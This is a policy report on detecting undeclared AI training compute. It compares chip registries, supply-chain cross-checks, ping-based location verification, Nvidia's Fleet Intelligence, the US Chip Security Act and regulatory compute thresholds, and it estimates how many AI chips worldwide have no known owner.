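# Chip registries, power data and satellite imagery as independent evidence of undeclared AI training compute

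## What undeclared AI compute is and why it must be found from outside

Undeclared AI compute means AI chips in use that their owner has not reported to whoever is entitled to know about them, such as a national regulator or, under a treaty, another state. Governments and researchers who want rules for the most powerful AI systems have mostly tied those rules to computing power ("compute"), and such rules cannot be enforced on compute that nobody knows about. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for choosing compute: large-scale training needs physical facilities and a great deal of electricity, sellers can refuse to supply the chips, and engineers can count the operations. Datasets and algorithms lack these features.

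### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. A cluster is a set of chips working together, usually in one building with fast links between them. A data centre is a facility that houses one or more clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led from the US research institute RAND, also counts chips scattered over many places as one cluster if a single entity controls them.

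Training produces a model. Chips pass a very large body of data through it and adjust its numerical weights a little at each step, for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The same chips can do both, so a cluster bought for one can be used for the other.

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that year, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40 per cent of that peak, one chip performs about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so a run the size of R1's needs about 1,300 H100s for three months.

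### Attestation, and the chips that give none

Ideally, the hardware itself would report what chips are doing. Attestation is a signed report from a chip, or from hardware attached to it, about its identity, location or work. Baker and colleagues base it on secure boot, a feature that makes the chip accept only approved system software when it starts up. That software signs messages with a private cryptographic key, held on the chip, that the chip's owner cannot read or overwrite. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that a message came from that chip and that nobody altered it on the way.

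With Confidential Computing, two parties agree on a program, the chip runs it on data that neither shows the other, and only the signed result comes out. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all built or announced versions, though Baker and colleagues expect the existing ones to be hackable. Devices outside the chip could also sign their own measurements. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes power meters and bandwidth monitors that engineers could fit to existing machines, though these could not attest to what the machines were computing.

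Much computing will give no attestation. Older chips lack the necessary parts, and replacing them will take years: Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, then another four years before enough chips have them. Other chips have the parts, but their owners have switched reporting off. Baker and colleagues treat that as tampering, which random inspections could reveal if the inspectors know where the chips are. According to the UN board, TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so a scheme could begin with very few firms. However, a chipmaker whose government has not joined the scheme has little reason to add the parts.

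The last category is secret sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) uses the term "dark compute" for undeclared facilities that a state might use to evade an agreement. A chip at such a site can be new and fully working, but its owner never lets a report reach the verifier, the party that checks whether the rules are kept.

The verifier cannot tell these cases apart, or distinguish them from having no chips at all. Signed reports prove that the chips sending them exist, but the verifier can tell that reports are missing only if it already knows how many to expect. That number has to come from evidence the owner cannot switch off.

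### Completeness and correctness

Verification involves two questions that are often merged. Completeness is whether the verifier knows of every chip. Correctness is whether the known chips do what their operator, the party running them, has declared. An on-site inspector who checks every job at a declared data centre can establish correctness there without learning anything about a second data centre elsewhere. Similarly, a complete list of chips doesn't show what any of them is computing.

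Baker and colleagues' framework also separates correctness from completeness, under slightly different names. Their goal is to show that all large-scale use of AI compute (thousands of high-end chips over several months) follows the rules. They divide this use into declared and undeclared. For declared uses, the operator must have done the work described, and that work must satisfy the rule. Undeclared uses are unreported jobs, run either on a cluster the verifier knows about or on one it doesn't. Baker and colleagues classify both as incomplete declarations. For finding chips, it is clearer to call an unreported job on a known cluster a failure of correctness, because meters and inspectors inside the building can catch it, and to reserve completeness for hidden clusters, where the verifier has no known building to put them in.

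They also distinguish hidden clusters that stand alone from those inside known data centres. Satellite imagery should be much worse at detecting the second kind, since the building and its cooling already have an innocent explanation.

Why the hidden cluster matters so much follows from a small piece of reasoning in the same paper. A party bent on cheating will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. If *p*₁, *p*₂, … are the detection probabilities for the separate routes, the regime's overall detection probability is roughly the smallest of them:

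*P* = min(*p*₁, *p*₂, …)

Suppose a regime catches 95 per cent of false declarations and 95 per cent of unreported jobs on known clusters, but only 20 per cent of hidden clusters. A cheat who knows this would use a hidden cluster and face a 20 per cent chance of being caught, which more spending on the first two routes would not raise. The formula doesn't account for a cheat who spreads a violation thinly over several routes. Baker and colleagues would address this by setting a lower threshold for each route, such as half the overall figure.

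Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. Writing for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, they divide the work into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and locating existing ones. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of the attention went to monitoring known chips. They expect locating existing chips to fail first as smaller clusters become dangerous.

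Baker and colleagues are skeptical of outside evidence. None of their six main layers of verification relies on satellite images or public information, which they class as less robust supplements. They also prefer to account for chips rather than electricity, because electricity has so many other uses. These are fair criticisms of each signal taken alone. But the on-chip and off-chip layers they rate more highly work only on hardware that a verifier has already found or tracked, which leaves insiders who talk and intelligence services as the other ways to find hidden clusters.

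### Three signals

Chip records are the first place to look because so few firms can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and that only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. An analyst can therefore estimate how many chips exist and subtract those traced to an owner or site, exported, or retired. The unaccounted remainder is a rough upper limit on how many chips anyone could be hiding. A chip registry would shrink that remainder by recording each chip from manufacture through every transfer to its present owner and site. Without one, sales records usually identify a company but not an address.

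An operator can avoid paperwork more easily than it can avoid using electricity. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock. Its load factor (average use divided by peak use) is therefore close to 1, while power use in most commercial buildings rises and falls with the working day. A utility's meters record facility power, which is all the electricity the site draws. An analyst who can estimate the share that reaches the computers, called IT power, can then estimate chips and FLOP. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run at full power through the night. As of April 2026, Ansari had found no published study that measured the false-alarm rate of detecting AI training from power use.

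The third signal is the footprint: the buildings, cooling equipment, power lines and heat that an observer can detect from outside. Cooling is the most revealing part, because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so a large site needs a lot of cooling equipment for its floor area. Imagery shows where a site is, which chip records do not, but it reveals little about what is inside. Moving a site also changes what is visible, which is why the researchers examined thermal, acoustic and visual detection of underwater sites.

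### Who is looking

How much of this evidence anyone can collect depends on who they are. A domestic regulator has legal powers. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* provides for yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 and incident reports within 72 hours. These powers mostly concern models and risk management. They also depend on the regulator knowing who the developer is, so they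 are little help in finding an unknown one. The regulator's main advantage in a search is that utilities and importers answer to the same government, so a legislature could give it access to meter readings and customs records.

A rival state has no such authority abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten sort detection methods by the access they require: satellites need no one's consent, aircraft need airspace that the target can close, and power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation. The rival state also has intelligence services, with informants and intercepted communications, and it may control part of the chip supply chain. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find such evidence hard to verify. A treaty could add declarations and inspections, but only at sites that someone has named.

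Open-source researchers work with building permits, company documents and commercial satellite images. The research group Epoch AI has used these to identify facilities holding about 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. Open-source researchers cannot compel anyone to answer their questions, but anyone can check their work. Intelligence services and regulators bound by confidentiality cannot easily let outsiders check theirs.

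### How large a cluster has to be found

No search can find every chip, so the compute thresholds in laws and proposals serve here as a measure of how good a search needs to be. The laws use these thresholds to put duties on developers who train above them, not to guide searches. Ansari observes that the EU, US and UK approaches have all relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. The last column of the table below applies the earlier arithmetic (90 days, 40 per cent of peak) to each threshold.

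| Law or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | Status, December 2026 | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10²³ (indicative) | In force | 32 |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | In force | 3,200 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | 32,000 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Enacted, effective January 2027 | 32,000 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Enacted, first duties January 2027 | 32,000 |
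| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, with other criteria | In force, most penalties deferred | 32,000 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked January 2025 | 32,000 |
| Draft US federal bill | 10²⁵ | Circulating in October 2026 | 3,200 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² monitored, 10²⁴ prohibited | Proposal | 3 and 320 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ prohibited | Proposal | 3,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁵ licensed, 10²⁷ prohibited | Proposals | 3,200 and 320,000 |

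The lower European figure comes from Commission guidelines of July 2025, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* summarises. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, lists the higher one alongside the California and New York thresholds. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* reports that New York's original bill covered developers spending over $100 million a year on compute, before amendments brought it close to California's law. South Korea's act has applied since 22 January 2026, but the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes a grace period of at least a year in which the ministry will generally hold off on investigations and fines.

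The US federal government currently has no compute threshold. A 2026 executive order set up a voluntary regime for frontier models and left the threshold to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The draft bill in the table is Anthropic's. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports investor David Sacks's objection that a threshold of 10²⁵ would eventually cover much smaller companies. The treaty figures come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, except for Scher and colleagues' own.

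Whether outsiders can reasonably hope to detect undeclared compute depends on its scale, which can vary enormously. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs a site of around 32 megawatts. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 3 megawatts, which is below the 10 megawatts above which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellite detection is reliable, and an operator willing to wait a year could complete it with about 800 chips. Scher and colleagues propose a much lower limit, forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would pass their monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, but would need roughly five years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP.

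A threshold meant to catch a given capability also has to fall over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute that capability requires. Developers can also move some of the work from training to inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design and perhaps 10²⁴ in another that reasons longer or samples more answers at inference. By the table's arithmetic, that reduces the training cluster from 32,000 H100s to 320. The second design needs more chips later to run the model, but none of the threshold regimes surveyed in that paper attaches any obligation to inference.

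## How a chip registry works and what exists today

A verifier can more easily find a cluster of a few thousand chips if it knows how many chips exist and who bought them. A chip registry would provide this information by tracking every chip from the factory to its current owner. Each entry would list the chip's serial number and model, its past and current owners with dates, the building it is in, and its status (in use, in storage or scrapped). No government has announced a registry that covers every AI chip, but several partial substitutes exist.

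A registry differs from a customer list in that every chip gets an entry when it is made, whoever buys it. Both parties to a transfer also report it, so the seller's outgoing chips have to match the buyer's incoming ones. An auditor can then check any holder with the same sum:

stock at end = stock at start + chips received − chips passed on − chips scrapped

A distributor that starts the quarter with 500 chips, receives 2,000 and reports selling 1,800 should have 700 left. If an inspector counts 400, then 300 chips are unaccounted for. This calculation traces the missing chips to one firm and one quarter, which a national total cannot do.

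### One chip from factory to scrapyard

An H100 does its arithmetic on a single piece of silicon called a die. TSMC prints about 60 dies on each wafer, and some fail testing. A packaging plant mounts each good die beside five stacks of high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Only the finished chip has a serial number that later buyers can check, so a registry can track individual chips from that point on but mostly compares totals for the earlier stages.

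Nvidia designs the chip but usually doesn't sell it directly to the company that will run it. The chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller first, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Step | What a registry would record | Who could falsify it |
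|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafers started, working dies per wafer, customer | The factory, or a customer buying through a front company |
| Memory | Stacks shipped, and to which packaging plant | The memory maker or the plant |
| Packaging and final test | Finished chips and their serial numbers; failed units | The packaging plant |
| Server maker | Which chips went into which server; the buyer | The server maker, or a buyer with a false identity |
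| Distributor, reseller | Both parties, date, delivery address | Either party, or both together |
| Owner | Site, installation date, later moves | The owner |
| Resale | Old owner, new owner, new site | Either party, or both together |
| Scrapping | Serial number, proof of destruction | The owner or the recycler |

False entries get easier to make further down the table. The factories are few and very large, and an auditor can compare their books with the orders of long-standing customers. Resellers are numerous, and some may exist for only a single deal. In Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025), CSET's Jacob Feldgoise describes a server company selling to a buyer it believes is legitimate but who is actually in China. The two reports would then match, but the entry would still be wrong. Two-sided reporting catches a false report by one party, but it fails when both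 lie or one has deceived the other. Someone therefore also has to inspect the hardware, at least for a sample of owners.

A buyer could also deceive a factory by ordering through a front company. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, covers allegations that Huawei bought advanced chips this way. Scrapping needs a separate check, because chips fail in normal use and an owner could report working ones as dead. A recycler's certificate is weak evidence unless an inspector can match serial numbers to the destroyed parts.

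Nvidia has changed its account of chip diversion. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) contrasts two statements by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, and that the supply chain had "sources of leakages". Caro's explanation is that Nvidia grew by selling to everyone, without needing to know where its chips ended up.

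### Why production is countable

Tracking chips by hand is an old practice. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes employees who watched a production run, travelled with the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. According to the article, this is expensive and open to abuse, and it is hard to account for millions of chips at every stage.

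For AI chips, the task is smaller upstream because there is one dominant factory owner and only three memory makers. Only a few companies, the largest being TSMC, can do the advanced packaging that joins die and memory. An auditor therefore needs access to perhaps a dozen firms to estimate nearly all production outside China.

The number of firms also matters because their records can be checked against one another. Suppose a factory understates its yield, the share of dies that work, by five percentage points. At 60 dies per wafer, that hides three working dies per wafer, or 30,000 over a run of 10,000 wafers. Turning those dies into H100s also takes 150,000 memory stacks and 30,000 places on a packaging line. To keep the chips hidden, at least one memory maker would have to report false figures too, as would the packaging plant if another company runs it.

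The match will never be exact, because different chips use different numbers of stacks, some stacks fail, and plants hold inventory for months. A small discrepancy could have an innocent cause, so the cross-check limits large-scale cheating better than small-scale. It also covers only participating countries. Huawei's current AI chips come largely from SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, and a registry based on TSMC's records would miss them unless China joined.

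### Three proposals

The idea of counting chips to verify AI rules goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In this design, chips occasionally save snapshots of the model weights in their memory, and owners keep a transcript of each training run. Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips and check that the snapshots match the declared runs. The sample can be small. If an owner uses 1,000 of 10,000 chips for a forbidden run, an inspector who draws 30 at random has about a 96 per cent chance of detecting it, because the probability of missing every chip used in the run is about 0.9³⁰, or 4 per cent.

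That figure assumes the inspector draws from all 10,000 chips. If the owner leaves the 1,000 that did the forbidden work out of the declaration, the inspector cannot detect that work, however many of the other 9,000 they examine. Shavit therefore adds supply-chain monitoring by the countries that produce chips, so that nobody can secretly acquire chips and understate the total. In the terms used earlier, the snapshots establish that the declaration is correct, and the supply-chain count establishes that it is complete.

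Shavit acknowledges the system's main weakness, which is that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to find them. Because developers could train on these chips or on ordinary consumer hardware, the system can reliably detect only runs above a certain size. Shavit expected old chips to matter less as newer ones outperformed them.

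Baker and colleagues emphasize chain of custody, an unbroken record of who has held each chip since it left the factory. This is a stricter standard than a file of invoices, which shows that ownership changed but not where the chips were between the seller's warehouse and the buyer's building, or whether the same chips arrived. Their rule that cheats choose the weakest route also applies within the chain. If inspectors watch the factory closely but nobody checks resales, chips will go missing at resale.

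Both approaches work best on chips not yet made. Scher and colleagues start with chips already sold. Governments would use sales records, among other evidence, to trace existing chips to their owners, then gather the chips in monitored facilities. Their limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to chips kept outside these facilities. Once the chips are in a limited number of known buildings, inspectors can count them directly instead of relying on incomplete records. New chips would be monitored from production onward.

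Consolidation is the most thorough of the three and the most demanding for owners, who would have to move working equipment. Sales records identify only buyers who used their real names, so the chips that are hardest to trace are the least likely to reach a monitored facility. A registry started today could be nearly complete for chips made after it opened, but its coverage of older chips would also depend on those sales records.

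### Licences, customer checks and location verification

A registry is distinct from several other tools that public debate often treats as the same thing. An export licence permits a particular shipment to a particular buyer. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Commerce Department rules of November 2026 require one for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A licence creates a useful record at the border, but a sale within the United States does not need one, and a licensed chip can move after it arrives. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export-control agency, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Customer checks are similarly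 limited because they establish who is buying a chip but not who will have it two years later.

Location verification relies on the chip to help report where it is. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats a central registry as a separate, complementary mechanism. The difference matters a great deal for undeclared compute, because an owner can end a chip's location reports by disconnecting it from the network but cannot erase the factory's record that the chip exists. The two mechanisms are also more useful together, because when a chip stops reporting, the registry gives the verifier a serial number, a last known owner and an address to visit.

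The most promising version measures delay. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer signed with its own key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* between server and chip satisfies

*d* ≤ 100 × *t* kilometres

If a chip's reply reaches a server after three milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres of that server. It is usually closer, because real cables bend and equipment adds delay. An operator can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than physics allows, so a chip can seem farther from a server than it is, but not nearer. Each measurement gives a circle around the server, and the chip lies where the circles from several servers in different places overlap.

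CSET's report *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared this method with the alternatives in October 2026. As Tavenner relates, they reviewed physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which included satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and the delay method, which they call ping-based location verification. Only physical inspection and ping-based verification met all four of their criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

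The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result. The simulations cover export enforcement, where the smuggled chip was supposed to report in, so they don't measure how well pings would find a cluster whose owner never connects it.

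The method is also imprecise, and it cannot show who is using a chip remotely. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. A registry with an address for each chip would be more precise if the addresses were correct.

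CSET rated inventory tools poorly, and registries could have the same weaknesses. If owners fill in the entries and nobody checks them, a registry is an inventory tool with wider coverage. Its advantage comes from upstream records, which the owner does not write, and from downstream inspections.

### The Chip Security Act

The main legislative attempt in the United States is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that by July lawmakers were moving to attach the act, with two other export-control measures, to the annual defence bill. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the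 chip measures on 3 December.

Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the defence bill text released on 8 December includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news digest, reports that the negotiated text includes the Chip Security Act and that the bill goes next to the House Rules Committee on 9 December, then to final votes in both chambers. So the act is close to passage but is not yet law.

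The March committee version of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require the Secretary of Commerce to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad within a year of enactment. The mechanism would have to be good enough to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted the chips. The Commerce Department would choose its form, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic on-site audits. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and pings. Negotiators may have changed the bill's wording since March.

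CSET's assessment suggests that pings or physical inspections would give the government evidence it could rely on, while a company's written assurance would add little to what exporters already provide. Rehman, who disclaims any legal training, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, and an owner who knows the date of a visit has time to rearrange the building.

As introduced in 2025, the act allowed the Commerce Department to record the location and current end-user of each covered chip, which is close to a full registry. But it applied only to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not cover a secret cluster built in the United States with chips bought there. CSIS notes that exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This would help only if exporters noticed the evidence.

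In the United States, Executive Order 14110 briefly required companies to report the existence, location and computing power of any domestic cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The requirement lapsed with the order in January 2025, and its threshold was too high to cover any of the smaller clusters this report is concerned with.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia, the largest chip designer, has started tracking some of its own products. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for managing large numbers of chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes a small program on the customer's servers that collects data on the chips' health, integrity and inventory. The service combines this data with communication delays to estimate where the chips are.

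Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it will require "neocloud" providers outside the United States (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) to use the tool. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips so far, which is less than a quarter of the number smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, by one estimate. Nvidia will also keep visiting customer sites after delivery. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers there are joining a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, which would give them a commercial reason to accept monitoring.

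Voltgrid News points out that the release has no start date or list of chip models, and doesn't address what happens to a company that refuses or whether BIS will receive data outside audits. Signed attestation works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The requirement also doesn't cover American cloud companies or anyone who buys chips for their own use.

Fleet Intelligence is therefore a partial inventory of cooperating customers. It could supply the last few rows of a registry for one manufacturer's recent chips, but it would omit any site that has never installed the program. It is also unclear whether a vendor's reports about its own customers count as outside evidence.

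### Objections

The industry's broadest complaint is that tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and co-sponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in private that of course they could do it, though they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this. Foster has an interest in the bill, so his word alone is not strong evidence. The November requirement supports his account, though, since Nvidia is now making a form of location tracking compulsory for some buyers.

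Estimates of direct cost are low. IAPS thought a software system based on delay could cost under $1 million. Sellers may mostly lose time. Richard Rudometkin, of the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the new licensing rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed screening, but that he would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. A registry would add paperwork to every sale. The cost of that paperwork is probably small compared with the price of AI servers, though it would be a greater burden for a reseller handling a few machines than for Dell.

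Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location means little without context. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is right, and it applies equally to a registry. But someone looking for undeclared compute needs only a list of chips that should be accounted for, to compare with what inspectors find.

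The most technical dispute is about security. In R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), Mark Dalton objects that ping-based tracking would open a network path into the trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a chip that protects confidential work. The tracking would also need between 39 and 500 trusted servers around the world, by CSET's figures, and attackers could flood these with traffic or tamper with the delays. CSET recommended signing the replies in firmware, because software is the cheapest option but the least secure, and hardware is the most secure but cannot help with chips already sold. Dalton calls firmware merely the least bad choice.

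Supporters have responded more convincingly to Nvidia's warning about backdoors and kill switches. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause doesn't address Dalton's concern that a channel built only for reporting might have flaws. A registry built on sales records and inspections avoids that problem because it needs no change to the chip.

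A registry would contain sensitive data. A company's chip count and delivery dates reveal much about its plans, and addresses are useful to thieves. Shavit's design keeps models, training data and settings confidential, but inspectors still have to know how many chips each owner has, because they draw their sample from the registry. A national regulator could keep the entries confidential and publish only totals, as statistical agencies do with company data. Rival states would find it harder to share a registry, because a list of the largest clusters would also help an attacker choose targets. They might exchange totals by chip model and disclose an address only when inspectors select that site for a visit.

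## How many chips the records fail to account for

Until a registry exists, anyone looking for undeclared compute has to estimate the unaccounted remainder from sales records. The sum resembles an auditor's check on a single distributor, applied to the whole world:

*U* = *P* − *T* − *R* − *S*

*U* is the number of chips that remain unaccounted for, *P* is the number makers have sold, *T* is the number analysts can trace to an owner, *R* is the number owners have retired, and *S* is the number still in transit to a buyer. For a single country, an analyst would also add imports and subtract exports.

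Epoch AI publishes detailed figures for the first two terms in two datasets, one on chip sales and one on who owns the chips. Estimates of the other two terms are mostly guesswork.

### The balance at the end of 2025

Koopmanschap and Barten used these data to report that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. They call the units chips, but the numbers are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and 71 per cent of 20.2 million is 14.3 million. Adding Epoch AI's estimates of about 550,000 H100-equivalents for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and 852,000 for CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, gives the same 15.7 million. The unit matters because one chip can count as more than one H100-equivalent. Epoch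 AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates Google's TPUv7 at about 2.3 H100s.

| Part of the balance | Million H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sold since 2022 | 20.2 | Makers' revenue and chip prices |
| Five largest cloud and internet companies | 14.3 | Shares of Nvidia's revenue; their own custom chips |
| xAI and CoreWeave | 1.4 | Capacity of their sites; company filings |
| Chinese companies, as a group | 1.1 | Official sales; estimates of Huawei's output |
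| Everyone else | 3.4 | Whatever is left |

The last two rows make up the remainder of 4.5 million, most of which probably has an ordinary explanation. "Everyone else" includes dozens of smaller neoclouds, state-backed projects outside the United States, businesses that buy their own servers, and national laboratories. Tesla has told investors that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

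The stock has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and that shipments of Google's TPUs alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If the stock also grew 2.6-fold over 2026, it would end the year at about 52 million H100-equivalents, and nearly 12 million of those would be untraced if the untraced share stayed the same. While the stock keeps growing, records must account for a larger share of it each year to keep the number of untraced chips constant.

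### How the errors add up

The remainder is a small difference between two large estimates, so modest errors in either can swamp it. If the errors in the four terms were unrelated, they would combine as

σ*U*² = σ*P*² + σ*T*² + σ*R*² + σ*S*²

where σ is the typical error in each term. Suppose sales and traced holdings are each uncertain by 5 per cent, which is 1.0 million and 0.8 million units. The combined error is then about 1.3 million, or 29 per cent of the remainder, before anyone has considered retirements or transit.

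Five per cent is a generous assumption. Nvidia does not consistently publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them by dividing Nvidia's revenue by estimated chip prices. Epoch AI lists $102.3 billion of compute revenue for Nvidia's 2025 fiscal year, which is 3.4 million chips at an average price of $30,000 or 3.1 million at $33,000. In most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent ranges, the top is about twice the bottom. Some of those errors should cancel when an analyst adds up many chip models and quarters, but the error from using too low a price in every quarter would not.

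The errors are not unrelated, either. Epoch AI did not count the chips in Microsoft's or Amazon's buildings. It started from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, used analysts' reports to divide that half among them, and applied the shares to its own estimate of Nvidia's sales. It then adjusted for bulk discounts of 5 to 10 per cent, which alone add 3 to 6 per cent to the number of chips these companies got for their money. For this part of the balance, the calculation is closer to

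*U* = *P* × (1 − *s*)

where *s* is the traced share. An overestimate of sales now inflates the traced holdings too, so the two errors partly offset each other. But an error of three percentage points in *s*, applied to the whole stock, moves the remainder by 600,000.

This method also limits what the balance can reveal, because both sides of the sum derive largely from the seller's books. An auditor catches a dishonest distributor when the buyer's books disagree with the seller's, but here a company that secretly bought through intermediaries would produce no mismatch, and its chips would be counted under "everyone else". The estimates for xAI and CoreWeave are better evidence because they start from what the owners have built or disclosed. CoreWeave, for example, reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI also compared Microsoft's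 and Meta's capital spending with their estimated purchases and found the two plausibly consistent, but that is a loose check on millions of chips.

The remainder is sensitive to counting errors. In April 2026, Epoch AI discovered that it had counted about a million H100-equivalents twice, because its model had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. That was 5 per cent of the world total but more than a fifth of a 4.5 million remainder. If Koopmanschap and Barten's figures predate the correction, their remainder should be about 3.5 million.

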